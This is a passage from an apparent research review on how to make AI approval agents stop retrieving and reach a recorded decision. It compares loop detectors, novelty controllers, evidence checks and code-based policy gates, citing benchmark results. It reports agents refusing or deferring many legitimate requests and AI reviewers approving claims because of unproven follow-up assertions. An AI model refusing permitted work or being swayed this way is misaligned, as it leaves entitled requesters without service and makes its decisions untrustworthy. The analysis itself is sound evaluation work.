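Suppose the designer's agent opens the three files it needs and then alternates between the contractor policy and a policy on building security:

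| Read | File | Times in a row | Times in total | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake form | 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | Contractor policy | 1 | 1 | |
| 3 | Background-check report | 1 | 1 | |
| 4 | Security policy | 1 | 1 | |
| 5 | Contractor policy | 1 | 2 | |
| 6 | Security policy | 1 | 2 | |
| 7 | Contractor policy | 1 | 3 | Warning |
| 8 | Security policy | 1 | 3 | Warning |
| 9 | Contractor policy | 1 | 4 | Retrieval ends |

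If an agent alternated between two searches, a detector that looked only for consecutive repeats would never count past one, and the agent could continue until the context window overflowed. Yu and colleagues mention a run with such a cycle between two policies. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, a help page for LangGraph's step-limit error, also uses a two-step cycle as its example of an infinite loop.

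Including the returned text in the key has two advantages. If the manager uploads a missing report during the run, the list of files in the submission folder changes, so checking the folder again doesn't count as a repeat. A request that keeps failing does count, because it returns the same error message each time. The detector would therefore have ended the reading in T-0007 at the fourth identical result for the ethics policy, whether that result was the policy itself or a "file not found" message.

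A stricter rule that blocked any second read of the same file would cause mistakes, because an agent may need to return to the contractor policy after opening the report, for instance to check how recent the background check must be. After a summary removes the policy from the context, the harness should reset the count for that file, but not the overall call limit. If the overall limit were also reset, an agent whose summaries kept deleting the policy could reread it forever.

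After detecting a repeat, TokenOps first adds a correction to the prompt and then halts the run, which leaves the request undecided. Under a separate rule, it switches to a cheaper model at about 80% of the budget and can tell the agent to answer from what it has. That instruction suits an agent that has already opened the right files. Switching to a cheaper model seems a poor choice for approvals, because that model would take over just as the agent has to decide.

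An agent can also easily evade an exact-match detector by accident, because searches for "contractor screening" and "screening of contractors" count as different calls even if they return the same files in a different order.

### Measuring what each search adds

Novelty measures catch reworded searches because they compare the documents that come back. Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, define the novelty of a search as:

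novelty = documents not returned by any earlier search / all documents returned by this search

A search's novelty is the share of its documents that the agent has not already seen. If a search returns five documents and the agent has seen three, the novelty is 0.4. The researchers first followed seven research agents through long question-answering runs and found that novelty fell over time. Most of the agents were close to their final accuracy after several searches but kept searching.

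Their remedy is a controller, a separate language model that reviews each step using four signals:

- **Document novelty**, which carries the most weight.
- **Query similarity**, which is high when the agent has barely changed its search since the last one.
- **Aspect coverage**, the share of the question's requirements that the agent has covered, with half credit for partial coverage.
- **Similarity to the original question**, which guards against drift. Without it, an agent could score well on novelty by reading unrelated documents.

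Coverage is the only one of these signals that requires a model to read the documents. In the designer's case, an agent that had established her status and the 60-day gap but had not found the report would have covered two of the three requirements, a coverage of 0.67.

The controller then continues, intervenes or stops. To intervene, it uses another prompt to criticise the recent searches and write a substantially different search. Under its instructions, which contain no numerical thresholds, the controller should continue by default and stop only when novelty has stayed near zero for many steps and earlier interventions haven't helped.

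The table shows the results on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult questions.

| Agent | Searches, without and with | Accuracy, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DR | 77.8 → 33.6 | 37.9% → 47.9% |
| WebWeaver | 75.0 → 50.7 | 47.8% → 51.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 50.3 → 36.8 | 32.0% → 34.9% |
| ReAct | 35.3 → 25.4 | 35.7% → 39.1% |
| CPM-Explore | 29.6 → 21.7 | 30.5% → 29.7% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 28.3 → 27.0 | 23.0% → 26.4% |
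| CPM-Report | 14.4 → 18.2 | 11.7% → 12.0% |

With the controller, the agents made 14 fewer searches on average, and their accuracy rose by about three percentage points. The controller's calls added about 10% to the time an agent spent on a question. CPM-Report tended to stop too early, and the controller made it search more, which a call limit cannot do.

Some of the gain may come from better searching rather than better stopping. Without the controller, one agent made 89 searches for an actress prosecuted over a play and never answered. With it, a suggestion to look at Greece under military rule brought up five relevant documents at once, and the agent answered correctly after 13 steps. The controller and the prompt that writes new searches also both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model than most of the agents used, which may have helped. However, ReAct and WebWeaver already ran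 on that model and still improved by more than three points. Soudani and colleagues don't compare the controller with a plain call limit, the most useful test for anyone choosing between them.

Removing the novelty signal cut GPT-oss-20b's accuracy from 26.4% to 17.2% and its searches by more than half, so the controller was evidently stopping the model too soon. Coverage helped less consistently. Agents using it found more of the relevant documents on BrowseComp-Plus, where the questions list their own requirements, but mostly did not on two other datasets where a model had to write the list. Approval rules usually state their conditions, which should make coverage easier to judge.

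The controller also made some runs worse. One agent found the right actor but tried to confirm where a film director had gone to university, which no document in the collection recorded. The controller kept proposing new directions for about 30 steps, and the agent answered after 63 steps instead of 32. In another run, the controller stopped an agent that had found the right film, but the agent didn't name it in its final answer. In 35% of the BrowseComp-Plus runs that the controller stopped, the agent found more of the relevant documents than it had without the controller, and in 18% it found fewer.

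CPM-Explore lost more on NeuCLIR, a set of 74 research topics, where the share of relevant documents it found fell from 52.1% to 42.5%. The drop was statistically significant, although Soudani and colleagues write that performance improved or held steady for every agent.

For approvals, I would change the rule so that the agent decides when its searches turn up few new documents. A research agent that keeps seeing the same documents may need a more imaginative search. The designer's agent would see them again because it had already opened everything relevant, and a more imaginative search would only lead it to more policies.

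### Replaying stopping rules on the same drafts

Stopping rules are hard to compare fairly because a model may behave differently each time it runs. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) avoids this problem by recording each run once, at full length, and then working out where each rule would have stopped it.

The runs came from a loop in which one agent drafts an answer and another criticises it, for up to six rounds. Both had the source paragraphs from the start, so the study measures redrafting rather than searching. The main rule compares the meaning of successive drafts and stops after two very small changes in a row. These are the results on 60 test questions, compared with always running six rounds:

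| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small changes in a row | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always the first draft | 1 | −86% | +0.030 |
| The critic approves | 6 | 0% | 0 |
| Small changes, critic's approval or no gain in quality | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best round, chosen in hindsight | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

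Running all six rounds gave an average quality score of 0.670 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing drafts saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but stopping after three rounds saved more. Waiting for the critic's approval saved nothing. The rule that also checked quality stopped early but used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds, because a model had to grade every draft.

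The hindsight result probably overstates what a better rule could achieve. The scores came from an 8-billion-parameter model and were noisy, and picking the highest of several noisy scores raises the average even when the drafts are equally good. The noise also prevented Shrivastava from formally ruling out a small loss of quality for the 38% and 53% savings. The questions had short answers that often needed only one draft, which favours stopping early. An approval also has a short answer, but it can depend on an exception in a file the agent hasn't opened, and comparing drafts would not reveal that exception.

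### A combined rule from a competition

Several weak rules can cover for one another. Ran, Alaofi and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at the MMU-RAG NeurIPS 2025 Competition*, describe a question-answering system that stops searching when any one of three conditions holds:

stop if tokens > 20,000, or coverage = 1, or rounds ≥ 5

The token condition keeps the collected text within the model's context window, which was set to 25,000 tokens, and leaves room for the answer. Coverage reaches 1 when the model judges that it has enough information for every part of the question. If neither condition ends the search, it stops after five rounds. The system also keeps a list of past searches so that the model can avoid repeating them.

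The system won an award for open-source entries, but Ran and colleagues didn't test the stopping rule separately, so its contribution is unknown. The system's best feature for approvals is that it writes an answer whichever condition ends the search, whereas most of the framework limits end the run with an error.

An approval agent could use a similar rule. Retrieval would end when the agent reads the same unchanged file for the fourth time or has made 11 model calls, and the harness would reserve the twelfth call for the decision. These numbers are guesses, and a company with longer policies would need higher ones. The agent should still be able to answer "documents missing" or escalate on the twelfth call.

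These counts would be the same for an agent that had read the form, the rule and the report as for one that had read 11 irrelevant policies. The first agent should approve the designer's contract and the second should pass the case to a person, but the harness can't distinguish them without checking the contents of the files.

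## Which rules stop an agent when the evidence is enough to decide?

To check whether an agent has read the right files, a harness needs a list of what the decision depends on. It compares the retrieved text with the list and ends the search once the text supports every item. In question answering, rules of this kind have reduced searching with little loss of accuracy, although a simple limit sometimes did about as well. If the list omits an applicable rule, the agent can stop too early.

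The harness should do this checking, because Zhang and colleagues found that stating a stopping rule in the prompt did not reliably make agents stop when they had enough evidence. No published test appears to have applied such a check to an approval agent that keeps rereading policy, so most of the results below come from other tasks.

### Checking each step of a question

Roh and Han's HALT method breaks a question into the facts needed to answer it. For "When did this director's mother die?", those are the mother's name and the date of her death. Before the search starts, a language model uses only the question to predict which facts will be needed and writes a claim for each. After each round of searching, a second model compares every new sentence with every claim and labels the pair a match, a partial match (the right page but the wrong fact) or no match. The harness keeps the best label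 for each claim and ends the search when every claim has a match.

The savings described earlier relied on the datasets' own annotated lists of facts, which a deployed agent would not have. The table shows the results when a model wrote the lists instead. The agent had 3 billion parameters and could search for up to eight rounds. It was tested on 1,000 questions from each dataset. Each cell gives the share of correct answers and the average number of rounds.

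| Stopping rule | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 18.2%, 5.5 rounds | 30.6%, 5.7 rounds | 7.6%, 5.5 rounds |
| HALT | 18.5%, 4.6 rounds | 30.5%, 4.7 rounds | 7.5%, 5.4 rounds |
| Always five rounds | 18.7%, 5 rounds | 30.9%, 5 rounds | 7.6%, 5 rounds |
| Always three rounds | 18.4%, 3 rounds | 29.4%, 3 rounds | 6.6%, 3 rounds |

With a list written by a model, HALT did about as well as always stopping after five rounds. On 2WikiMultihopQA, stopping after three rounds gave almost the same accuracy with a third fewer searches. A developer wouldn't know the best limit in advance, but these results give little reason to add HALT unless the list is good. The agent also answered most questions wrongly however long it searched, so stopping early couldn't lower its accuracy much.

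HALT sometimes stops too soon. On HotpotQA, with the annotated list, it got 40 questions wrong that the full search got right, and 31 right that the full search got wrong. When Roh and Han gave it the claims from a different question, it still ended 20% of the HotpotQA searches, so the second model probably finds some matches that aren't there.

HALT can also fail to stop a search. It never did so when none of the generated claims named a correct entity. When the agent had to search all of Wikipedia instead of a few paragraphs per question, HALT ended only 6.4% of HotpotQA searches, down from 67.6%. The searches it doesn't end still need a call limit. In a timed test of 100 questions, HALT with a generated list took 14% less time per question, but its checks process more tokens than they save.

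The same check can keep a search going. On 511 HotpotQA questions, the 7-billion-parameter agent stopped before HALT had found support for every claim. Making it continue until every claim had support or the budget ran out raised its accuracy on those questions from 16% to 32%.

### Naming the missing fact

*Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang, 2026) presents CERTIFY, a system that records how the facts in a policy combine, which a flat list would not show. For example, one policy may require both a background check *and* a signed contract, while another accepts either a background check *or* a director's waiver. A program starts with the facts found in the documents and keeps adding whatever follows from them until nothing new follows. CERTIFY answers only if the program has derived the answer. Otherwise, it abstains and reports which fact it could not find.

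To test this, Zhang paired each question with a copy whose supporting passage had been deleted from the collection. CERTIFY wrongly answered about 8% of these unanswerable copies. It named the deleted fact in 88% of the abstentions that could be checked. But it was cautious, answering only 44% of the answerable questions on 2WikiMultihopQA and 23% on MuSiQue.

In the same tests, HALT answered 6.6% and 2.4% of the answerable questions and made two to three times as many model calls as CERTIFY. The comparison puts HALT at a disadvantage because Zhang made the agent abstain whenever HALT had not accepted the evidence, whereas Roh and Han let the agent answer even then.

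For approvals, the named fact is the most useful part, because the agent can return it with the label "documents missing".

### What an agent must show before it may stop

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes a stricter check called evidence-carrying termination. It uses three records:

- The **contract** lists every item the final answer must contain. The agent cannot change it during the run.
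- The **ledger** is the harness's record of each tool call, including what it returned and whether it succeeded.
- The **certificate** is the agent's proposed answer. For each item, it gives a value, the ledger entries that support it, and any calculation used.

An ordinary program then checks that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger, and that no required item is missing. Every cited entry must exist, come from a successful call, and concern the right person and period. Finally, the program redoes the calculations. In the designer's case, it would subtract the two dates again to confirm the 60-day gap, and would reject a report about another contractor. If any check fails, the program returns "continue" with the reason.

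The main test used invented data tasks, such as lookups, totals and date comparisons. In 66 runs, the agent started without information that it needed and could still retrieve. An existing controller let 40 of these runs finish without proper support, while evidence-carrying termination let none. A language model that reviewed the full record did worse than evidence-carrying termination. It let 18 of the runs finish too early and held back 21 of 66 other runs that were ready to finish.

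However, blocking a bad ending did not always lead to a good one. Liu's totals imply that 31 of the 66 incomplete runs later finished with support, compared with 26 under the controller. The other 35 ended without a completed answer, on a budget of four decisions and three extra tool calls, so if they had been approval requests, they would have been left undecided.

The method controls when an agent *may* stop but never requires it to. The MiMo agent in T-0007 never proposed a decision, so the program would have had nothing to check. An approval system could use the method to check proposed approvals, but it would need a separate rule to end the search. The check adds about 4,700 tokens and a quarter of a cent per run.

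### Conditions that can still change the label

Approval policies suit this kind of checking because their rules usually state conditions. The harness could list the conditions of each applicable rule and have the agent mark each one true, false or unknown, with a citation. *PolicyGuide* (2026) treats a condition as established only when a tool result confirms it, so the user's word is not enough. For example, the background check report would prove that the designer's check was completed, but a ticked box on the manager's form would not.

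The agent can stop when no unknown condition could change the label. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a paper on checking the results of agent tests, defines sufficient evidence in much the same way. Adapted to approvals, the definition says that for any two possible cases *a* and *b*:

if evidence(*a*) = evidence(*b*), then label(*a*) = label(*b*)

Two requests that look the same on the evidence must have the same correct label. A program can test this by trying every combination of values for the unknown conditions and working out the label for each. Ten unknown conditions give 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly.

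The table below is an illustration, not a study result. It shows the designer's request after the agent has opened the form, the policy and the report.

| Rule | Condition | Status | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background check | She is a contractor | True | Intake form |
| Background check | She returns within 90 days | True | Intake form, 60 days |
| Background check | A completed report is on file | True | Report |
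| Contract extension | She works through an outside agency | False | Intake form |
| Contract extension | The work runs past the original term | Unknown | None |

The extension rule applies only if both of its conditions hold, and one is false. The label is therefore "approve" whatever the value of the other condition, so the harness ends retrieval, even though a cautious agent might open another file to check it. Before the last read, the report was also unknown, so the label could have been "approve" or "documents missing", and the agent was right to continue.

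Under this rule alone, the agent would search forever if the form omitted the date her last contract ended and no other file contained it, because that date could change the label. The harness therefore needs a second stopping rule. Once the agent has looked in the places where a fact should be, it should return "documents missing" and name the fact. Similarly, if the agent looks once in a submission folder and the report isn't there, it should change "on file" to false.

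### What is another read worth?

The table treats each condition as known or unknown, but an agent may be only fairly sure that a request complies. In 1945, Abraham Wald published a method for deciding under this kind of uncertainty, which tests hypotheses one observation at a time. After each observation, the tester updates a ratio that compares how likely the results so far would be under each of two hypotheses. The tester accepts one hypothesis if the ratio reaches an upper limit, accepts the other if it falls to a lower limit, and otherwise keeps observing. Limits of roughly 19 and 1/19 hold both error rates to about 5%.

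A second copy of a policy is equally likely under both hypotheses, so reading it doesn't change the likelihood ratio. An agent that only rereads policies can therefore stay between the decision limits indefinitely.

Wald's limits depend on the error rates the tester will accept. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, instead weigh the cost of errors against the cost of reading. Their rule is to continue only if:

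chance that the next document matters × value of perfect information > cost of reading it

The value of perfect information is how much better a decision would be, on average, if an agent knew the truth. Suppose the agent thinks a request has a 0.9 probability of complying. A wrongful approval is a loss of 10 units, and a wrongful denial is a loss of 2. Approving has an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1, and denying has an expected loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the agent should approve if it has to decide now. Knowing the truth would remove the expected loss of 1, so perfect information is worth 1 unit.

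If settling the matter is worth 1 unit, a read that settles it with probability *q* and otherwise reveals nothing is worth *q* units. The agent should read only if *q* is greater than the cost of the read. If a read costs 0.05 units, the agent should read only when the chance of settling the matter is above 5%.

The value of information changes with the agent's estimate:

| Probability of compliance | Expected loss from approving | Expected loss from denying | Value of perfect information |
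|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.83 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.98 | 0.10 |

More information is most useful when approving and denying are equally good choices, which here happens at a probability of about 0.83, not 0.50. The agent can also ask the manager for a document. If asking would settle the matter and the delay counts as a loss of 0.5 units, asking is better than deciding immediately at 0.90 but not at 0.99.

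Rereading unchanged text that is still in the context adds no new information, so *q* should be close to zero, though perhaps not exactly zero, because a model can miss an exception the first time. If a second read has a 2% chance of catching a mistake, it is worth 0.02 units, which may justify one reread, but a hundredth reread is probably worth nothing.

The calculation is less helpful when reading is very cheap. If one unit is $100 and a read costs five cents, the agent should continue whenever *q* is above 0.05%, or one in 2,000. A model is unlikely to estimate such a small chance accurately, and one that always estimates 1% would never stop. The harness could prevent this by counting the applicant's delay as a cost and setting *q* to zero for any file the agent has already read twice.

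Fletcher and Stevenson tested their rules on 1,000 simulated patent decisions, half of which involved an earlier invention that should have blocked the patent. In one setting, their simplest rule stopped after an average of 3.4 documents per application and led to the right decision 89% of the time. A method designed to find a target share of the relevant documents stopped after 2,148 and always led to the right decision, but the gain in accuracy did not justify the extra reading.

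That conclusion depends on the assumed weight of errors relative to reading. In this setting, missing an earlier invention counted as only as bad as reading 200 documents. All the rule's errors were misses of this kind, and it wrongly cleared about 22% of the applications it should have stopped. A company that screens contractors would probably give such mistakes more weight, and the same rule would then make the agent read more. In a second test on medical reviews, a fixed limit of 100 documents beat the new rules in one of three settings.

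An agent deciding whether to keep reading should consider what the unread material could add, as well as how likely it is that the evidence is already sufficient. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in choosing which tools to give an agent, where even a perfectly calibrated estimate of sufficiency can lead to stopping at the wrong point. An agent that is 60% sure it has enough evidence should continue if it hasn't opened a background-check report, but stop if only old newsletters are left.

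Looking only one read ahead can also be a mistake. The designer's agent could next open the policy or the report. Neither would settle her case alone, but together they would. Feng and colleagues therefore compare stopping now with the best result available from any selection of further tools.

### Training a model to stop

A developer can also train a model to choose how long to search. During training, *AutoSearch* (Sun, Chong and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a provisional answer after every search. The number of searches it takes to reach the first correct answer is treated as the number the question needed. If that number is two, each of those two searches earns a reward of about 0.15, and most later searches receive a penalty of 0.1.

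Across six question-answering datasets, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 48.0% of questions correctly with an average of 1.27 searches. Search-R1, trained from the same base model, answered 46.8% with 2.36 searches. Without the reward for efficiency, a smaller version of AutoSearch made 3.28 searches per question instead of 1.36, and its accuracy was one percentage point lower.

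The method needs training questions with known answers, and for approvals a correct label can be a lucky guess. If 80% of the training requests end in approval, a model that writes "approve" after opening only the form will usually be right, so training will reward it for skipping the policy. Requiring the right rule number as well as the right label, as EntCollabBench does, would make lucky guesses rarer. The risk of deciding too early is plausible, since *DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding that search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered too early in 76.5% of the runs examined.

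### A statistical guarantee that an empty answer can meet

In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) evaluate a statistical method for making an agent's answers more reliable. After the agent has finished searching and written its answer, the method splits the answer into separate claims, scores each by its similarity to the retrieved passages, and deletes those below a threshold. The threshold comes from sample answers whose claims have already been fact-checked. With a 95% target, the method should leave about 95% of answers with no unsupported claims.

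At that target, only 17% to 60% of answers had any claims left, depending on the model and dataset. For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, the share of answers with claims that were fully supported rose from 65% to 89%, but only 17% of all answers still had claims. Each dataset contributed only 60 questions, so these figures are uncertain.

The filter runs only after the search, so it can't determine when an agent should stop searching. It also counts an empty answer as fully supported, so an approval agent could meet the target by never issuing a decision. This kind of guarantee is therefore a poor safeguard against commitment failure unless the developer also measures how many requests get a decision.

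### Who identifies the applicable rules?

All of these methods can miss a requirement, though the consequences differ.

| Method | Who identifies the requirements | What happens if one is missed |
|---|---|---|
| HALT (Roh and Han) | A model, from the question | The search can end too early |
| CERTIFY (Zhang) | A model, from the question | The system can certify an incomplete answer |
| Evidence-carrying termination (Liu) | Whoever writes the contract | The program accepts an answer without it |
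| Value of information (Fletcher and Stevenson) | Nobody, but a score estimates which documents matter | The reader can stop before reaching the document |
| AutoSearch (Sun and colleagues) | Nobody, because the model learns from correct answers | The model can stop early and leave no record of the gap |
| Statistical filter (Rehman and Yeh) | Nobody | The filter can delete claims but can't add the missing one |

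In Zhang's tests, lists that a model wrote from the question worked about as well as the datasets' own. That probably won't hold for approvals. A question about when someone's mother died implies the facts needed to answer it, but a request to rehire a designer doesn't imply a 90-day rule on background checks, so the list for an approval has to come from the policy.

Voboril's loan checker builds its list of rules before any application arrives. A model goes through the bank's 90 policy paragraphs and extracts the rules that an application can satisfy or break, and people can then inspect and correct the list. In five separate runs, the model extracted 37 different rules, of which 33 appeared every time, including all 16 that an expert had marked as critical. This shows that the extraction is consistent, but the count would not include a less important rule that the model missed in all five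 runs.

The list also fixes the amount of work. The bank's checker made one check per rule, 36 per application, and then finished. An agent working through such a list has much less opportunity to keep moving between policy files than one that searches for rules as it goes.

The checker made mistakes even when it had the right rules. It missed 2 of 13 known policy exceptions in 11 real loan applications. In one case it recognised the exception but marked the rule as satisfied because the application already mentioned the exception. In the other, it could not tell whether some loan conditions belonged to the new loan or an old one. Most of its "missing information" verdicts involved documents it could not access.

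An approval agent could work through a list like this by elimination. Every rule would start as possibly applicable, and the harness would cross it off once the agent showed that one of its conditions was false. A rule the agent overlooked would stay on the list and block approval, whereas an agent that built its own list would never notice the omission. Many rules should drop out quickly. Because the designer is a contractor, for example, the harness can cross off every rule that covers only employees. Rules with vague conditions would be harder to exclude, and an agent trying to settle all of them could again keep reading indefinitely, so the harness would still need a call limit and a person to receive the unresolved cases.

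## How can a system make sure every request ends in a recorded outcome?

A stopping rule ends the search but doesn't decide the request. One way to get a decision every time is to leave less of the decision to the agent. The model gathers the facts, ordinary code applies the policy, and any request the code can't settle goes to a person with an explanation. Researchers have tested parts of this design, mostly on customer service and question answering, but apparently never on an approval agent that keeps rereading policy.

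### An explicit decision layer

An agent usually assesses the evidence and chooses its next step in the same model call. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) separates the two. The model estimates the probability that the evidence is sufficient, and code applies a fixed rule to that estimate. The system keeps retrieving evidence until the estimate passes a threshold or the budget runs out.

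One test used 150 general-knowledge questions and a very small IBM model. The system started with three passages and could retrieve more up to twice. On 50 of the questions, the answer appeared only after more retrieval. When the model chose whether to continue, it ended up with the answer on 14% of these questions. When code made the choice from the same model's estimate, the figure was 88%. (Both figures come from the results table. The text gives 12% and 86%.) In 64% of the model's failures, it had written that the answer was missing and then stopped anyway.

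Zhang and colleagues found the same gap between judging and acting, but their agents kept searching when they should have stopped. Sun's decision layer made the system search more, even on questions where the first passages already contained the answer. The layer would shorten an approval agent's reading only if the estimate rose once the agent had the rule and the report, and nobody has checked whether it does.

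The split also makes faults easier to find. In another test, the system had to schedule a meeting from a request with missing details, and code determined whether to ask a question or create the event. With Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the system succeeded 75% of the time when one detail was missing. The logs showed that the model had identified the missing detail and the code had correctly chosen to ask, but the questions were often about something the user had already supplied. After Sun restricted the part that wrote the questions to the missing details, success rose to 100%. If an approval agent kept logs like these, a developer could tell whether it had misjudged the evidence or had judged it correctly but kept reading.

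Writing the rule into the prompt doesn't always work as well as enforcing it in code. In the hardest version of a task that involved identifying a person from a partial description, the coded rule succeeded every time and the prompted rule 35% of the time. The code also tracked which candidates a failed guess had ruled out, information the prompted model didn't have.

### Compiling the policy into checks

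A decision layer for approvals has to take its rules from the written policy. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate called JevAct that compiles a policy in advance. For each action an agent might take, a language model writes yes/no questions about the conversation, a Boolean expression that combines the answers, and Python code that checks dates, amounts and other facts in the records. The expression can allow for alternatives. For example, the airline policy in the tests allows a cancellation if any one of four conditions holds.

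For the designer's request, the compiled rule might look like this:

```
needs_check = is_contractor and days_away <= 90
may_approve = report_on_file or not needs_check
```

When the agent proposes an action, the code checks the records, and a separate model estimates the probability that the answer to each question is "yes". An answer counts as "no" only if that probability is 5% or less. If the action fails these checks, the gate discards it and returns the failed conditions to the agent, which can try again.

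The tests used simulated customer service. On telecom tasks, the share solved in all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points across eight models, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 39.5% to 80.7%. On airline tasks, that share rose for four models and fell for two. The code seems to have contributed more than the questions. In a single trial on the airline tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 50% without the gate, 57% with only the questions, 68% with only the code, and 72% with both.

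These gains may not carry over to other settings. The telecom improvement disappeared when a different model played the customer. With gpt-oss-120b as the airline agent, flagging actions at random helped as much as the real checks, so the benefit there came from having a second try. The checks also missed 42 of 101 incorrect actions in a labelled sample, because the compiled questions covered the policy and not what the customer had asked for.

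Like evidence-carrying termination, JevAct acts only when an agent proposes something, so it would not have helped in T-0007. It also tends to let doubtful actions through. An uncertain answer counts as "yes", and an error in the compiled code counts as no violation. After two failed attempts, the gate accepts the next proposal without checking it. That keeps a customer from waiting forever, but an approval system should send the third attempt to a person instead.

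### Letting code make the decision

Canale extends this idea by proposing a design in which agents read the project file, extract facts and point out inconsistencies, and a program then applies the policy to their findings. Other software attaches the evidence and checks that the system has authority to approve. Anything unresolved goes to a person. Like the bank's loan checker, the program evaluates each rule once, so it can't get stuck rereading.

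Canale tested only the program, which made no mistakes on 1,700 reviews. Among the language models, Gemini 3.8 Flash also reached the correct decision every time, while DeepSeek v4.1 Flash did so on 1,619. The facts came in structured form, so the test leaves out extraction, the step that the design gives to agents and the one where an agent could still read indefinitely.

Some facts may not be in the files an agent can read. Canale built two versions of a project with identical text in all 26 Word documents. One version required approval and the other required changes because the supplier's due-diligence status differed, and that status appeared only in a separate data file. An agent limited to the Word documents could not tell which version it had, however often it reread them, so its only useful response would be to ask for the supplier's status.

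*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of compiled rules that a large logistics carrier uses to review disputes over liability for damaged parcels. The system's 1,193 lines of Python were right on 79.6% of 993 past cases. Claude Opus 4.6, given the same rules as a prompt, was right on 69.8%. Approving every case would have been right on 74.6%, so the code did only five points better than that, and the prompted model did worse.

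The ten-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of using code, because the team had also improved the program daily for 22 days. The ranking reversed on a separate set of 139 cases, where Opus, with only a minimal prompt, was right on 82.7% and the code on 74.1%. Code reliably returns an answer, but its accuracy depends on how well the rules fit the cases.

### Supplying the records in advance

If a program can work out which documents matter, it can put them in the prompt so that the agent doesn't have to search for them. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested this on requests such as paying an invoice to a new recipient. The agent had to establish whether the person asking was entitled to the action. Each task had two versions with the same request, one authorised and one not.

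In one condition, the agent received only the request. In another, it also received a short checklist of what to confirm. In the last, it received the full policy and the records that determined the correct decision. The table gives the average number of tool calls on requests the agent should have refused.

| Model | Request only | With a checklist | With policy and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 3.89 | 3.79 | 1.99 |
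| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 2.22 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 4.36 | 3.76 | 2.65 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 4.15 | 3.74 | 3.25 |

GPT 6.2 Astra made roughly half as many tool calls when given the records as it did with the checklist, and it succeeded on every task in both conditions. The other models succeeded on at least 98.6% of tasks in both. These scores were too high for the test to detect an improvement in accuracy from the records.

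The agents still made two or three calls on requests they only had to refuse, even though they had already been given the deciding records. Some of those calls presumably looked up the same records again. An agent prone to rereading could repeat such lookups many more times, so a system that supplies the records still needs a call limit.

Supplying records might help more with agents that stop too early. On a harder set of 100 tasks, where nobody supplied the records, GPT 6.2 Astra refused or deferred 31.8% of legitimate requests and GPT 6.2 Sol 45.2%. In more than half of their failures on legitimate requests, the agents had never opened the record that would have settled the question. But someone has to choose the right records in advance, as with a checklist.

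### Reviewers that answer in one call

The system can go further and remove all of the reviewer's tools. A reviewer that receives the criteria and the facts in one prompt, and must return APPROVE or DENY, can't loop over documents, but it can still fail to answer. When Zha and colleagues gave Opus the full rules as a prompt, an average of 54 of the 993 cases had no usable result because the service refused the call or the program couldn't read the reply. They left those cases out of the score.

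A forced answer can also depend on things that should not matter. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed reviewers a request, the written criteria and three similar past cases. In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rental ran out after ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in three of six tries. When it was also shown three weaker cases marked "DENY", it approved the request in none of six. When the researchers changed only those marks to "APPROVE", it approved the request in all six.

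The table shows the average effects over 65 close calls, in percentage points. The second column compares past cases marked "APPROVE" with the same cases marked "DENY". The third compares unmarked cases that deserved approval with unmarked cases that deserved denial.

| Model | Past decisions changed to "APPROVE" | Stronger past cases, no decisions shown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
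| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −19.0 |

The last three figures in the second column are not statistically distinguishable from zero, so larger models mostly ignored the old decisions, but the old facts swayed all of them. For example, a guest with ten minutes of hot water seems to have a minor complaint when compared with a guest who has no running water. The effect of old decisions on DeepSeek fell from 39.0 to 21.8 points when it was told that those decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the criteria. The researchers chose requests that DeepSeek sometimes approved and sometimes denied, so the effects are probably much smaller on clear cases.

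*The Follow-Up Effect* did use clear cases: 130 requests that each lacked one required item, so the correct answer was DENY. In each case, the customer claimed without proof to have the missing item. In six of seven combinations of model and reasoning setting, reviewers approved more often when this claim arrived as a separate message, after a reply of "Noted.", than when the same words were part of the request. The largest gap was 43.0 points, for Seed-2.0-Mini with reasoning on, which approved 94.4% of requests when the claim was separate and 51.4% when it was included. A repeat of the test reproduced the gap in four of the seven combinations. GPT-6.1-Sol, tested separately, approved none of the requests either way.

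In one insurance case, a customer had no proof of owning a broken stand mixer. Claude Haiku 5.5 denied the claim, then approved it after the customer replied that a receipt was attached, though none was.

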